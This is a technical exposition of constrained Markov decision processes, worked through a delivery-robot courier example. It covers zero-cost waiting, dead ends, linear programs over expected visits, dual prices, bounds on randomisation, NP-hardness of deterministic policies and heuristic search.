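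Counting attempts works almost as well as flipping the coin. A robot that makes up to four slow attempts and then waits forever delivers in 56.1% of episodes and fails in 2.95%.

In a transient model, for any policy with memory, some stationary policy is at least as good. This fails here because the expected number of visits can be infinite. The usual way to construct a stationary policy is to divide the expected visits for each action by the total for the state. On average, the mixture policy uses "slow" three times and "wait" infinitely many times, so "slow" gets probability zero and the resulting policy always waits.

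An absorbing "quit" state repairs the problem. Let $n_s$ and $n_q$ be the expected uses of "slow" and "quit". The balance equation for the depot and the fully spent budget give

$$n_s + n_q = 1 + 0.8\,n_s, \qquad 0.01\,n_s = 0.03,$$

so $n_s = 3$ and $n_q = 0.4$. The robot should quit with probability $0.4/3.4$, or about 12%, at each step and otherwise take the slow route. This stationary policy delivers in 57% of episodes, fails in 3% and quits in 40%.

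Quitting and waiting forever both result in no delivery and no wreck, so the new action does not improve on what the robot could already achieve. But the robot quits only once, which keeps the number of visits finite. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, use the same device in problems without budgets. If the optimal total cost is finite and at most zero from every state, they add a zero-cost action that ends the episode from any state, and the optimal cost stays the same.

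### When endless loops cost nothing

Zero-cost waiting is also a problem when there are no budgets. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point to optimal stopping problems, in which costs arise only on stopping. A policy that never stops has zero cost, so it violates the infinite-cost assumption, and their results no longer hold.

Bertsekas and Yu replace the infinite-cost assumption with a weaker one, that the optimal cost from every state is finite, and still require that a proper policy exists. The courier with a "wait" action shows what can then happen. The table compares three objectives, each without a budget.

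| Objective | Best over all policies | Best over proper policies | Solutions of Bellman's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps | 2 | 2 | 2 only |
| Lowest failure probability | 0 | 0.05 | every number up to 0.05 |
| Highest delivery probability | 0.95 | 0.95 | every number from 0.95 upwards |

The infinite-cost assumption holds for the number of steps but not for the two probabilities. For the failure probability, the equation at the depot is

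$$v = \min\{\,0.05+0.5v,\;\; 0.01+0.8v,\;\; v\,\}.$$

The optimal policy is to wait forever, which is improper. Value iteration that starts from 1 falls to 0.05, the best value among policies that finish. If it starts from 0.02, it stays there, and it reaches the true optimum of 0 only if it starts at 0. Policy iteration can also miss the optimum. If it starts with always-slow, one step of waiting has exactly the same value as another attempt, so it may stop even though waiting forever is better.

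For the delivery probability, the tie works in the opposite direction. Policy iteration can move from always-slow to always-wait, whose value is zero, then improve to always-fast and then to always-slow. Depending on how it breaks ties, it may repeat this cycle indefinitely.

An operator who asks for the lowest failure probability probably wants 5%, the lowest among robots that do the job. Bertsekas and Yu show how to compute such values reliably. Under their conditions, the best cost over proper policies solves Bellman's equation, and no other solution is at least as high in every state. Value iteration converges to this cost from any starting guess that is at least as high in every state. The cost of any proper policy is such a guess, for example the 10% failure probability of always-fast.

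They prove this by adding a small charge $\delta$ to every step. For the courier, always-fast then costs $0.10 + 2\delta$ and always-slow costs $0.05 + 5\delta$. Waiting forever has infinite cost, which restores the infinite-cost assumption. As $\delta$ shrinks to 0, the optimal cost tends to 0.05. With finitely many actions, a small enough charge gives a policy that is optimal for the original problem. Here $\delta$ must be below 1/60, because a larger charge gives always-fast the lower cost. The threshold is usually unknown, so their version of policy iteration reduces $\delta$ gradually.

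If the operator wants the optimum over all policies and costs are non-negative, Bertsekas and Yu offer a separate method that transforms the problem into an equivalent one satisfying the original two assumptions. In the failure example, 0 and 0.05 are the smallest and largest non-negative solutions of the equation, which illustrates the later result of Bertsekas described above.

With costs of both signs, the true optimum may not solve Bellman's equation. Suppose the robot shuttles forever between two stations, with a cost of 1 on each outward trip and −1 on each return. Bertsekas and Yu define the total of such a policy as the highest level to which the expected running total keeps returning. From the home station, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, so the total is 1. From the far station, it alternates between −1 and 0, so the total is 0.

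If a fair coin decides where the robot starts, the two cases cancel at every step, so the expected running total is always 0, and so is the total. Bellman's equation instead gives 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. Adding an exit that costs 3 from either station would give the model a proper policy, but the optimum would not change and the equation would still fail. The equation fails for the same reason in Bertsekas and Yu's own example, which has seven states.

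When actions range over a continuum, there may be no optimal policy. In a model equivalent to one of theirs, a robot pushes a door with a strength $u$ between 0 and 1. Each push costs $u$ and opens the door with probability $\sqrt{u}$, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the door opens. It needs $1/\sqrt{u}$ pushes on average, so its expected total cost is $\sqrt{u} - 1$ for any positive $u$. This cost keeps falling as $u$ approaches zero, but at zero the door never opens. Every positive strength therefore gives a proper policy, but no strength is best. With only finitely many strengths to choose from, a best proper policy would exist.

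### Budgets without transience

Several results extend the linear program over expected visits to constrained models in which some policies never finish. Each has a hypothesis that excludes the courier's free waiting.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* makes the simplest assumption, that every step has a strictly positive cost. It applies the model to routing, with several additive measures of a route's cost. In a finite model with a smallest step cost $c_{\min} > 0$, a policy with total cost $C$ lasts at most $C/c_{\min}$ steps on average, so any policy with a finite total cost also finishes. The assumption fails when waiting has zero cost. It also fits safety limits poorly, because a step with no risk has a failure cost of zero.

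Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy (2012), in *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints*, require only non-negative costs and a continuity condition that finite models satisfy, so the model need not be transient or absorbing. If the linear program has an admissible solution with finite cost, it has an optimal one that comes from a randomised stationary policy, and this policy solves the constrained problem.

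The wait example does not contradict this, because its objective is a reward for delivery, which is a negative cost. Replacing that reward with a non-negative cost would mean assigning a cost of 1 to every episode without a delivery, but a robot that waits forever never reaches a step at which that cost could be applied. The "quit" state provides that step, so the model can assign a cost of 1 to entering either "failure" or "quit". The expected total cost is then the probability of non-delivery, which is at least 43% under the 3% limit. All costs are now non-negative, and a stationary optimum exists, as the result requires.

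In a sequel with the same main title, Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) allow costs of either sign. They mainly assume that, without the budgets, the linear program for each cost separately has a finite optimal value. They also need a condition on the transition probabilities, which holds whenever the state space is finite or countable. Under these assumptions, if the program with budgets has an optimal solution, some stationary policy is optimal and achieves the same value.

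The proof splits the program's solution into the visits of a stationary policy and a surplus that circulates through the model without having entered from the starting state. If the surplus lowered one of the costs, adding it repeatedly would lower that cost without limit, which contradicts the hypothesis. Removing the surplus therefore never raises a cost, so the stationary policy is at least as good as the program's solution.

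When the courier may wait, the expected number of waits appears on both sides of its balance equation, as shown earlier. If this number is finite, it cancels and the equation limits the number of attempts. If it is infinite, both sides are infinite and any number of attempts satisfies the equation. Without a budget, the program's "delivery probability" is therefore unbounded, so Dufour and Piunovskiy's hypothesis fails.

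Budgets do not remove the problem. With a 7% limit, the program's solution would be seven slow attempts, with a delivery probability of $7 \times 0.19 = 1.33$. With a 3% limit, the probability would be 0.57, which happens to be correct, but the stationary policy extracted from that solution always waits. Dufour and Piunovskiy give an example with no decisions where the process stays in one state forever at no cost, but the program gives a total cost of −1.

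They also solve a realistic model that is not transient. A landlord selling a house receives one offer a month, at one of six levels from £100,000 to £200,000, and the level can change by one step from month to month. The landlord can accept the offer, wait, or look for a tenant. A tenant's rent offsets the maintenance costs, but the house can't be sold until the tenant moves out. The sale should take at most 24 months on average, and the expected maintenance costs net of rent should be at most £10,000.

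The optimal policy is stationary and uses up both budgets. It accepts the two highest offers, accepts £160,000 with probability 0.31, and looks for a tenant only at the lowest offer, with probability 0.82. The expected price is £167,100. The model is not transient, because a landlord who never accepts an offer never finishes. That policy has an infinite expected time, so it violates the first budget.

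The theorem's hypothesis still needs checking in this model. With the chosen numbers, a tenant moves out each month with probability 0.66 and a search succeeds with probability 0.2, so holding the house loses money over time. If tenants arrived more readily than they left, the landlord could profit by never selling. The net maintenance cost would then have no finite minimum, and the theorem would not apply.

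Piunovskiy and Zhang consider mixture policies instead. They assume non-negative costs and exclude models in which a policy with infinite expected visits is optimal. Under mild further conditions, a problem with $J$ budgets has a solution that mixes at most $J+1$ deterministic stationary policies. The wait example has one budget and violates these assumptions, but its optimum still mixes two such policies, always-slow and always-wait.

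### Dead ends

So far, a policy has counted as proper if it reaches any absorbing state. Schmalz and Trevizan require it to reach the goal, which is natural when the aim is to minimise the cost of getting there. By their definition, the courier has no proper policy, because every attempt can wreck the robot and leave it unable to reach the goal. The failure state is a *dead end*, a state from which the goal cannot be reached, so it violates the reachability assumption.

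Counting failure as another way to finish restores the assumption, but it also treats a wreck as a quick finish. Dead ends also need not be absorbing. If a robot rolls down a one-way ramp into a walled yard, it can drive around there forever, but no policy can take it from the yard to the goal or to a failure state.

Dead ends are easy to find in a model small enough for its states to be listed. The modeller marks the goal, then repeatedly marks every state with an action that has a positive probability of leading to a marked state, until no more states can be marked. The unmarked states are the dead ends, and the modeller must then decide what cost to assign to reaching one.

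One option is to replace every dead end with an absorbing state and add a fixed, finite penalty on entry. Schmalz and Trevizan use a transformation of this kind in their experiments to remove dead ends. As with the terminal cost for a wreck discussed earlier, a penalty that is too low encourages giving up. If the penalty is 100 steps, a robot with 150 steps left lowers its total cost by driving into the yard. If the penalty is high enough to prevent this, the robot may take long detours to avoid small risks.

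Another option is to add a "quit" action with a fixed cost to every state. Nobody then has to identify the dead ends in advance, because a robot trapped in the yard can quit. But this distorts the problem by capping every state's optimal cost at the cost of quitting, so the robot abandons any goal that would cost more to reach, even if reaching it is certain.

The penalty for quitting also affects what the courier does within a failure budget. Suppose it minimises its expected number of steps, with quitting counted as $r$ steps and the probability of failure limited to 3%. If $n_f$ is the expected number of uses of "fast", the balance equation is $0.5\,n_f + 0.2\,n_s + n_q = 1$. The candidates for the optimum are to quit at once, to use the whole failure budget on the fast route, or to use it all on the slow one. Their expected totals are $r$, $0.6 + 0.7r$ and $3 + 0.4r$ steps, respectively.

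| Price of quitting | Best policy | Delivers | Fails | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 steps | quit at once | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 to 8 steps | fast or quit | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| above 8 steps | slow or quit | 57% | 3% | 40% |

All three policies respect the safety limit. A penalty of five steps results in fewer than half as many deliveries as a penalty of nine, although five may seem reasonable for a job that takes two to five steps.

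A third treatment maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to choose among the policies that do so. It needs no penalty or price. It also breaks the courier's tie between taking the slow route and waiting, because waiting forever falls short of the 95% maximum and waiting for a while only adds time.

The drawback is that any gain in probability, however small, outweighs any cost. Suppose the courier had a third route that ended the episode with probability 1 in 10,000 per attempt and delivered in 95.1% of episodes. The rule would rank it above the slow route, which delivers in 95%, even though it would take 10,000 steps on average instead of five. The rule must also specify how to count episodes that miss the goal. Averaging the cost over successful episodes keeps it finite but ignores the time and energy the robot spends before a failure.

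In a constrained model, the operator can instead set a minimum delivery rate, because the delivery probability is also an expected total. The operator then doesn't have to decide how many steps a wrecked robot or an abandoned parcel is worth. Suppose that at least 50% of episodes must end in delivery, at most 3% may end in failure, and quitting takes one step. The policy with the fewest expected steps uses "fast" 0.14 times, "slow" 2.3 times and "quit" 0.47 times on average, for a total of 2.91 steps. Exactly 50% of its episodes end in delivery and exactly 3% end in failure.

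## Computing an optimal policy by linear programming

The policy at the end of the last section, which uses "fast" 0.14 times and "slow" 2.3 times on average, solves a *linear program*, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns. The same kind of program works for any finite transient model with any number of budgets. Solving it gives a policy, a Lagrange multiplier for each budget, and a short proof that no other policy does better.

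### The program

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an episode starts in state $x$, and let the unknown $n(x,a)$ stand for the expected visits to the pair $(x,a)$. The program is to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{x,a} c(x,a)\,n(x,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a n(x,a) = \eta(x) + \sum_{y,a} P(x \mid y,a)\,n(y,a) \quad \text{for every non-absorbing state } x,$$

$$\sum_{x,a} d_i(x,a)\,n(x,a) \le b_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,K, \qquad n(x,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x, a.$$

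The first condition requires visits to each state to equal starts there plus arrivals, which is the balance check from the courier example. It gives one row per state, and each budget adds one more. A model with 10,000 states, five actions in each and two budgets therefore has 50,000 unknowns and 10,002 rows, not counting the sign conditions. Most of the coefficients are zero, because an action usually leads to only a few states.

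Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, describe the program as a network flow. One unit of flow enters at the starting state, and the actions must route all of it to the goal. Their version has an extra row requiring the flow into the goal states to equal 1. In a transient model where every absorbing state counts as a goal, this row is redundant because the balance rows already force the whole unit out of the non-absorbing states. If only the customer's door counts as a goal, the extra row makes the courier's program infeasible because some flow always enters the failure state.

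### From visits back to a policy

A solution of the program is a list of numbers, and it is not obvious that any policy produces them. In a finite transient model, one always does. Write $n(x)$ for the sum of $n(x,a)$ over the actions, and let

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{n(x,a)}{n(x)}$$

wherever $n(x)$ is positive. In the other states, $\pi$ may pick any action. Replacing $n(y,a)$ by $n(y)\,\pi(a \mid y)$ in the balance rows gives

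$$n(x) = \eta(x) + \sum_y n(y)\,Q_\pi(y,x),$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities among the non-absorbing states under $\pi$. With $n$ and $\eta$ as row vectors, this becomes $n(I - Q_\pi) = \eta$. The inverse of $I - Q_\pi$ exists because the model is transient, and its entries are expected visits, so $n = \eta(I-Q_\pi)^{-1}$ lists the expected visits of $\pi$ to each state. Multiplying by $\pi(a \mid x)$ recovers every $n(x,a)$.

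Conversely, the visits under any policy, even one that uses the whole history, satisfy the balance constraints, because each visit to a state is either a start or an arrival. Normalising these visits gives a stationary policy with the same visits and hence the same totals. Stationary policies are therefore enough, which is the first of the two standard results that Chow and colleagues reported.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extend the argument to absorbing models with infinitely many states, where a matrix inverse is not available. They substitute the balance equation into itself $t$ times, which leaves a term proportional to the chance that the process is still running after $t$ further steps. This term vanishes as $t$ grows. Without an assumption like absorption, the result can fail, as it did for the courier that could wait at no cost. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision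 processes with total rewards* (1996) gives further examples, in which a non-stationary policy is transient but no stationary policy has the same visits.

The linear program does not determine which action to take in states with no visits. This is harmless if the robot never reaches those states, but the model may be wrong about that. A cautious default, such as the action with the lowest failure probability, is therefore better than whatever the software fills in. Rounding errors cause a similar problem. If a solver returns visits of $10^{-12}$ and $3 \times 10^{-12}$ for two actions, normalising them gives meaningless probabilities of 25% and 75%.

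### The courier at a 7% limit

The courier has one non-absorbing state and two routes, so its program has two unknowns:

$$\text{minimise } n_f + n_s \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.5\,n_f + 0.2\,n_s = 1, \quad 0.05\,n_f + 0.01\,n_s \le 0.07, \quad n_f, n_s \ge 0.$$

The balance row leaves the line segment from two fast attempts to five slow ones. Moving along it towards the fast end saves time and adds risk, so the optimum is the point where the failure budget runs out. Treating both rows as equations gives

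$$n_f = 0.8, \qquad n_s = 3.$$

The courier needs 3.8 steps on average, compared with 5 if it always picks "slow". It fails in $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 3 = 7\%$ of episodes and delivers in 93%. At each step it should pick "fast" with probability $0.8/3.8 \approx 0.21$.

We have to interpolate between visits, because the totals are linear in the visits and not in the action probabilities. Interpolating the probabilities would give 0.4, since the 7% limit lies 40% of the way from always-slow's 5% to always-fast's 10%. But a robot that picks "fast" with probability 0.4 at each step fails in about 8.1% of episodes, well over the limit.

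### Tossing the coin once

The guess of 0.4 is correct for a mixture policy. If the robot chooses always-fast with probability 0.4 before it leaves, and always-slow otherwise, it takes $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 5 = 3.8$ steps on average and fails in $0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 7\%$ of episodes. The expected visits are again 0.8 and 3, so every additive cost has the same expected total under this policy as under the stationary one.

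Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum give a formula for this conversion in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. If a policy randomises in a state, the weight of each action in the mixture is the expected number of times the policy chooses that action there, divided by the expected number of visits to the state if the policy always chose it there. For the courier, the weights are $0.8/2 = 0.4$ and $3/5 = 0.6$. The paper deals with discounted models, but the formula also holds for finite transient ones, because the reduction of Feinberg and Huang rescales both numbers in each ratio by the same factor.

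A third policy with the same totals randomises only once. Denardo and colleagues cite a theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with $K$ constraints, some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from some time onwards and uses at most $K$ extra actions before then. Here, the courier can make four slow attempts, make a fifth with probability 0.117, and then stay on the fast route until the episode ends.

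| | Draws at every step | Draws once at the start | Slow four or five times, then fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected steps | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Failure probability | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Finishes in one step | 26% | 32% | 20% |
| Takes more than ten steps | 4.7% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Standard deviation of steps | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Uses both routes in one episode | 45% | never | 40% |

An operator who dislikes long episodes should prefer the third policy, although nothing in the original problem distinguishes it from the others. If long episodes matter, the problem should include a separate cost for them, which would require tracking elapsed time in the state.

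The policies also distribute risk differently among customers. After the single draw, the robot has a failure probability of either 10% or 5% for the rest of the episode, so 40% of parcels travel at a risk above the limit once the outcome of the draw is known. A robot that draws at every step has a failure probability of 7% each time it is at the depot. The mixture has a practical advantage, since a dispatcher can make the draw and the robot can run a fixed program.

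### The price of a budget

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with one unknown for each row of the first. The courier's dual has a direct interpretation. Charge the robot a price of $\lambda \ge 0$ steps per unit of failure probability, and refund $\lambda b$ for the budget. For any policy within the budget,

$$C(\pi) \;\ge\; C(\pi) + \lambda\,(D(\pi) - b),$$

because the added term is zero or negative. The smallest value of the right-hand side over all policies, including those that exceed the budget, is therefore a lower bound on the constrained optimum. Finding it is an ordinary problem without budgets, in which each step costs $c + \lambda d$. The dual looks for the price that gives the highest bound. With several budgets, it is to

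$$\text{maximise } \sum_x \eta(x)\,v(x) - \sum_i \lambda_i b_i$$

subject to

$$v(x) \le c(x,a) + \sum_i \lambda_i d_i(x,a) + \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\,v(y), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

for every non-absorbing state $x$ and every action $a$, with $v = 0$ in absorbing states. The inequalities ensure that $v(x)$ never exceeds the priced cost of any policy from $x$.

For the courier, they are $v \le 1 + 0.05\lambda + 0.5v$ and $v \le 1 + 0.01\lambda + 0.8v$, which simplify to

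$$v \le 2 + 0.10\lambda, \qquad v \le 5 + 0.05\lambda.$$

The right-hand sides are the priced costs of always-fast and always-slow. After the refund of $0.07\lambda$, the bound is the smaller of $2 + 0.03\lambda$ and $5 - 0.02\lambda$. The first rises with the price and the second falls, so the best bound lies where they meet, at $\lambda = 60$. Both deterministic policies then cost 8, and

$$8 - 60 \times 0.07 = 3.8.$$

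The bound equals the cost of the policy found above, which proves that policy optimal. Readers can check this with two inequalities and a subtraction, without trusting the solver. In a finite model, the two programs have equal values if the first has a solution. In a 1998 sequel, *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman showed that under suitable conditions the values are also equal for transient models with countably many states.

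Earlier, 60 was the terminal cost at which the courier's best unconstrained policy switches from always-fast to always-slow. At that price, the two policies and every mixture of them are equally good, so the price alone does not determine how often the robot should use each route. The missing information comes from two rules, known as *complementary slackness*: an optimal policy uses only actions whose inequality holds with equality, and it exhausts every budget that has a positive price. Schmalz and Trevizan use these rules to recover a policy in an algorithm that avoids solving the full program over visits.

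The multiplier on the failure constraint is also the rate at which the optimum changes with the limit. Each additional percentage point of allowed failure saves 0.6 steps, so raising the limit from 7% to 8% would reduce the average to 3.2 steps. An operator can use this rate to check whether the limit is reasonable. Choosing 7% amounts to valuing a wreck at 60 steps of the robot's time. If replacing the robot costs as much as 2,000 steps, the limit is too loose, and always-slow is the achievable policy with the lowest total cost.

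### Impossible and idle budgets

In a transient model, every policy satisfies the balance rows, so a correctly built program without budgets always has a solution. If the solver reports that the full program is infeasible, either the budgets are too tight or the data contain a mistake. Minimizing one budgeted cost without any budgets gives its lowest achievable value. For the courier's failure cost, this minimum is 5%.

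Budgets can also conflict even when each can be met alone. In the version of the courier example where some failures injure a passer-by, always-fast fails in 10% of episodes and injures someone in 2%, while always-slow fails in 5% and injures someone in 2.5%. If the operator allows failures of any kind in at most 7% of episodes and injuries in at most 2.2%, a mixture that gives always-fast weight $w$ meets the first limit only if $w \le 0.4$ and the second only if $w \ge 0.6$, so no mixture of the two policies meets both.

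Solvers can return a certificate for such a conflict, in the form of a weight for each row. Here, adding the failure percentage to ten times the injury percentage gives

$$(5 + 5w) + 10\,(2.5 - 0.5w) = 30$$

for every policy, whereas the two limits allow only $7 + 10 \times 2.2 = 29$. The certificate therefore also shows the possible remedies. The operator can raise the failure limit to 8% or the injury limit to 2.3%, and either change is just enough.

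When a budget does not bind, some of it is left unused and its dual variable is zero. The table gives the solution of the original courier problem for several budget limits.

| Failure limit | Uses of "fast" | Uses of "slow" | Expected steps | Price of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | – | – | infeasible | – |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 60 or more |
| 7% | 0.8 | 3 | 3.8 | 60 |
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 2 | anything from 0 to 60 |
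| 12% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At exactly 5% and 10%, the shadow price is not unique, and a solver returns only one of the possible values. At these points, the saving from loosening a limit differs from the cost of tightening it, so an operator who wants to know the effect of a change should solve the program again.

A Lagrange multiplier of zero on the failure limit means that removing the limit would not change the optimum. The limit can still matter, because the estimates behind the multiplier may be wrong. If the fast route wrecks the robot with probability 0.065 per attempt, always taking it fails in 13% of episodes, which exceeds the 12% limit. When the limit is binding, the policy has no margin for such errors. If the true failure probability on the slow route is 0.012 instead of 0.01, the policy designed for a 7% limit fails in 7.6% of episodes.

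### How much randomisation a policy needs

The courier has one budget and randomises in one state. In general, with $K$ budgets, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states, however large the model is.

The proof uses the fact that if a linear program of this kind has an optimum, it has one that is a *basic solution*, in which the coefficient columns of the positive unknowns are linearly independent. Suppose $m$ states are visited in such a solution. The actions used lead only to these states or to absorption, so their columns have non-zero entries only in the $m$ balance rows for these states and the $K$ budget rows. At most $m + K$ such columns can be linearly independent, so at most $m + K$ actions are used. Each of the $m$ states needs at least one, which leaves at most $K$ extra actions.

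Only binding budgets count towards the limit on randomisation. The landlord in the previous section fully used both budgets and randomised at exactly two of the six offer levels. The simplex method stops at a basic solution. An interior-point method may return a policy that randomises more, because it can stop at a mixture of equally good solutions unless the user asks for a final "crossover" to a basic solution.

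A similar argument shows that an optimal mixture needs at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. Without budgets, a basic solution uses one action in each visited state, so the corners of the set of achievable visits belong to deterministic policies. Each budget cuts this set with a flat surface, and any corner of what remains lies on a face of the original set with at most $K$ dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of such a face is a weighted average of at most $K+1$ of its corners. Piunovskiy and Zhang credit Feinberg and Rothblum with the $K+1$ bound for absorbing models.

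Denardo and colleagues add that the policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in only one state. With one budget, the operator then needs two route maps that are identical except at a single junction. To extract the policies from the program's solution, their algorithm picks a deterministic policy that uses only actions with positive visits, subtracts the largest possible multiple of its visits, and repeats with the remainder. If it starts with always-fast in the courier's solution, it subtracts a multiple of $0.8/2 = 0.4$, leaving always-slow with weight 0.6.

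One could instead write a linear program whose unknowns are the weights of all the deterministic policies. This is convenient for the courier model, which has only two such policies, but larger models have far too many.

### Insisting on one deterministic policy

An operator may want a rule without randomisation, for example so that an auditor can predict what the robot will do. The best deterministic stationary policy for the courier is always-slow, which takes 5 steps on average, compared with 3.8 for the randomised optimum. Letting the robot count its attempts recovers most of the difference. If it switches to the fast route after five slow attempts, it takes 4.02 steps on average and fails in 6.6% of episodes. Switching after four attempts would take 3.77 steps but fail in 7.05% of episodes, just above the limit.

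Comparing the options is trivial with a single decision state but NP-hard in larger models. This means that an algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the input size could also be used to solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a short proof of NP-hardness for a closely related problem, using the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose items with the greatest total value while keeping their total weight within a limit.

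The idea can be shown without discounting by a robot that passes a fixed sequence of customers, after which the episode ends. The robot can serve each customer, which earns a known value and uses a known amount of charge, or drive on. Nothing is random, so a deterministic policy amounts to a list of customers to serve, and finding the most valuable list within a charge budget is the knapsack problem. The constraint in the 2026 proof is on the probability of exceeding a discounted cost, but the same argument applies here because the robot's path is certain, which makes that probability either zero or one.

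Suppose three customers have values of 9, 7 and 6 and charges of 6, 5 and 5, and the budget is 10. The linear program gives a randomised policy that always serves the first customer, who offers the most value per unit of charge, and serves the second with probability 0.8. This policy earns 14.6 on average. The best deterministic policy serves only the second and third customers and earns 13. Rounding the randomised policy would not find it, because the rounded policy would still serve the first customer.

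The example also shows that individual episodes can exceed an expected budget. In 80% of episodes, the randomised robot serves the first two customers and uses 11 units of charge, although its average is 10. If the battery holds only 10 units, the model should include the remaining charge in the state instead of limiting expected use.

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) proves that deciding whether some deterministic stationary policy achieves given totals is NP-complete, even with only two objectives. It also encodes the search as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some unknowns must be whole numbers. A common encoding adds an unknown $z(x,a)$ that is either 0 or 1, requires the values in each state to sum to 1, and imposes $n(x,a) \le N\,z(x,a)$, where $N$ is at least the longest expected episode length. Solvers often handle moderately large programs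 like this, but the worst-case time grows exponentially. By contrast, linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, as *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes.

*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) gives an approximation algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps, which are NP-hard even with two steps. The algorithm rounds the achievable values to a grid and records, for each state, step and grid value, the smallest failure risk at which that value can be achieved. The resulting policy is deterministic, stays within the limit and achieves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in $1/\varepsilon$. The guarantee requires that costs and values be non-negative and that each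 state share possible future states with only a fixed number of others at the same step, so it does not cover a map on which most routes eventually meet.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, such as positions in a continuous region, an optimal policy may not exist even in an absorbing model. Suppose a robot can gamble or commit at each stage $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. Gambling takes one step, then either ends the episode or moves the robot to the next stage, with equal probability. Committing ends the episode after exactly $2^i$ steps. A robot that gambles until stage $i$ reaches it with probability $2^{-i}$, so committing there adds $2^{-i} \cdot 2^i = 1$ expected step. The expected length of the episode is then $3 - 2^{1-i}$, compared with 2 if the robot never commits. If each step earns a reward of 1, the expected total reward can be arbitrarily close to 3, but no policy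 achieves 3.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study a class that excludes this behaviour. A model is *uniformly absorbing* if

$$\lim_{k \to \infty}\, \sup_\pi \sum_{t \ge k} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(T > t) = 0,$$

so that one cut-off makes the expected number of later steps negligible under all policies at once. Every finite transient model qualifies. If the action sets are compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that a model is uniformly absorbing exactly when its set of expected visits is compact, the property that guarantees an optimum for suitably continuous costs. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2024), in *A note on weak compactness of occupation measures*, extend the equivalence to a weaker notion of convergence, under conditions on the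 boundary of the absorbing set, and thereby settle a question that earlier work had left open.

Another difficulty is phantom solutions, which satisfy the balance equations but do not correspond to any policy. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give an example with two states that lead only to themselves and each other, and that the process can never reach from its starting states. Any equal number of visits to the two states satisfies the balance equations, because arrivals match departures. They show that every solution is the sum of a real policy's visits and a circulation like this one among states that no policy reaches. In a finite model, deleting unreachable states removes the phantom solutions. In an infinite model, under the same compactness and continuity conditions, it is enough to require that the solution give zero weight to every set of states that the process has zero probability of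 entering.

*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) shows that, for any policy in a uniformly absorbing model with $d$ bounded criteria, there is a stationary policy with the same totals that randomises among at most $d+1$ deterministic ones. If no single state ever has positive probability, as with an exact position on a map, one deterministic policy is enough because the state supplies the randomness. In December 2025, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved that a mixture with one draw at the start also needs at most $d+1$ deterministic policies. Since the objective counts as one of the $d$ criteria, this is one more than the $K+1$ that suffice at an optimum. The extra policy may be necessary because the theorem applies to every policy, including those far from optimal.

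## Solving large models by search and by pricing the constraints

The linear program over expected visits needs a balance row for every state the process might reach. That is manageable for a map with thousands of junctions but impractical in automated planning, where the modeller describes a task by a few variables and how each action changes them, and software generates the states. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

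Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, test a rescue vehicle on a four-by-four grid. Some squares may hold a survivor, and the vehicle finds out only by going there, so each of these squares is unknown, occupied or empty. Eight such squares have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations for every position of the vehicle, and twelve have 531,441. The full linear program solved every problem with eight uncertain squares, in about ten minutes each, but none with twelve within 30 minutes. Yet if a known survivor is nearby, the optimal policy may reach only a few hundred states.

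Two methods avoid most of this work. One builds the linear program gradually, adding only the states that look useful. The other removes the budgets and adds a weighted sum of the budgeted costs to the objective. It then solves a series of these problems with different weights (prices), using the fast search algorithms that exist for problems without budgets.

### Estimates that never exceed the true cost

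Both approaches need a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining cost from a state that the software can compute without exploring what lies beyond it. A heuristic is *admissible* if it never exceeds the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from that state. On a road map, the straight-line distance is an admissible estimate of the distance by road. If a detour is too long even by this estimate, the search can ignore everything beyond it.

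A common way to get an admissible estimate is to assume that the decision-maker can choose the outcome of each action. The courier would then deliver at the first attempt, so the estimate is 1 step, whereas the true minimum is 2. If the failure cost of each attempt is its chance of failure, the estimated failure cost is 0.01, and the true minimum is 0.05. A constrained problem needs an estimate for each cost, because an unexplored region may be quick to cross but too dangerous.

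### Growing the linear program

Trevizan and colleagues call their algorithm i-dual. It keeps a *frontier* of states that it has found but not yet explored, which at first contains only the starting state. It then repeats three steps:

1. Expand the frontier states that the current policy can reach, by adding their actions and the states to which those actions lead. Any new state that is not a goal joins the frontier.
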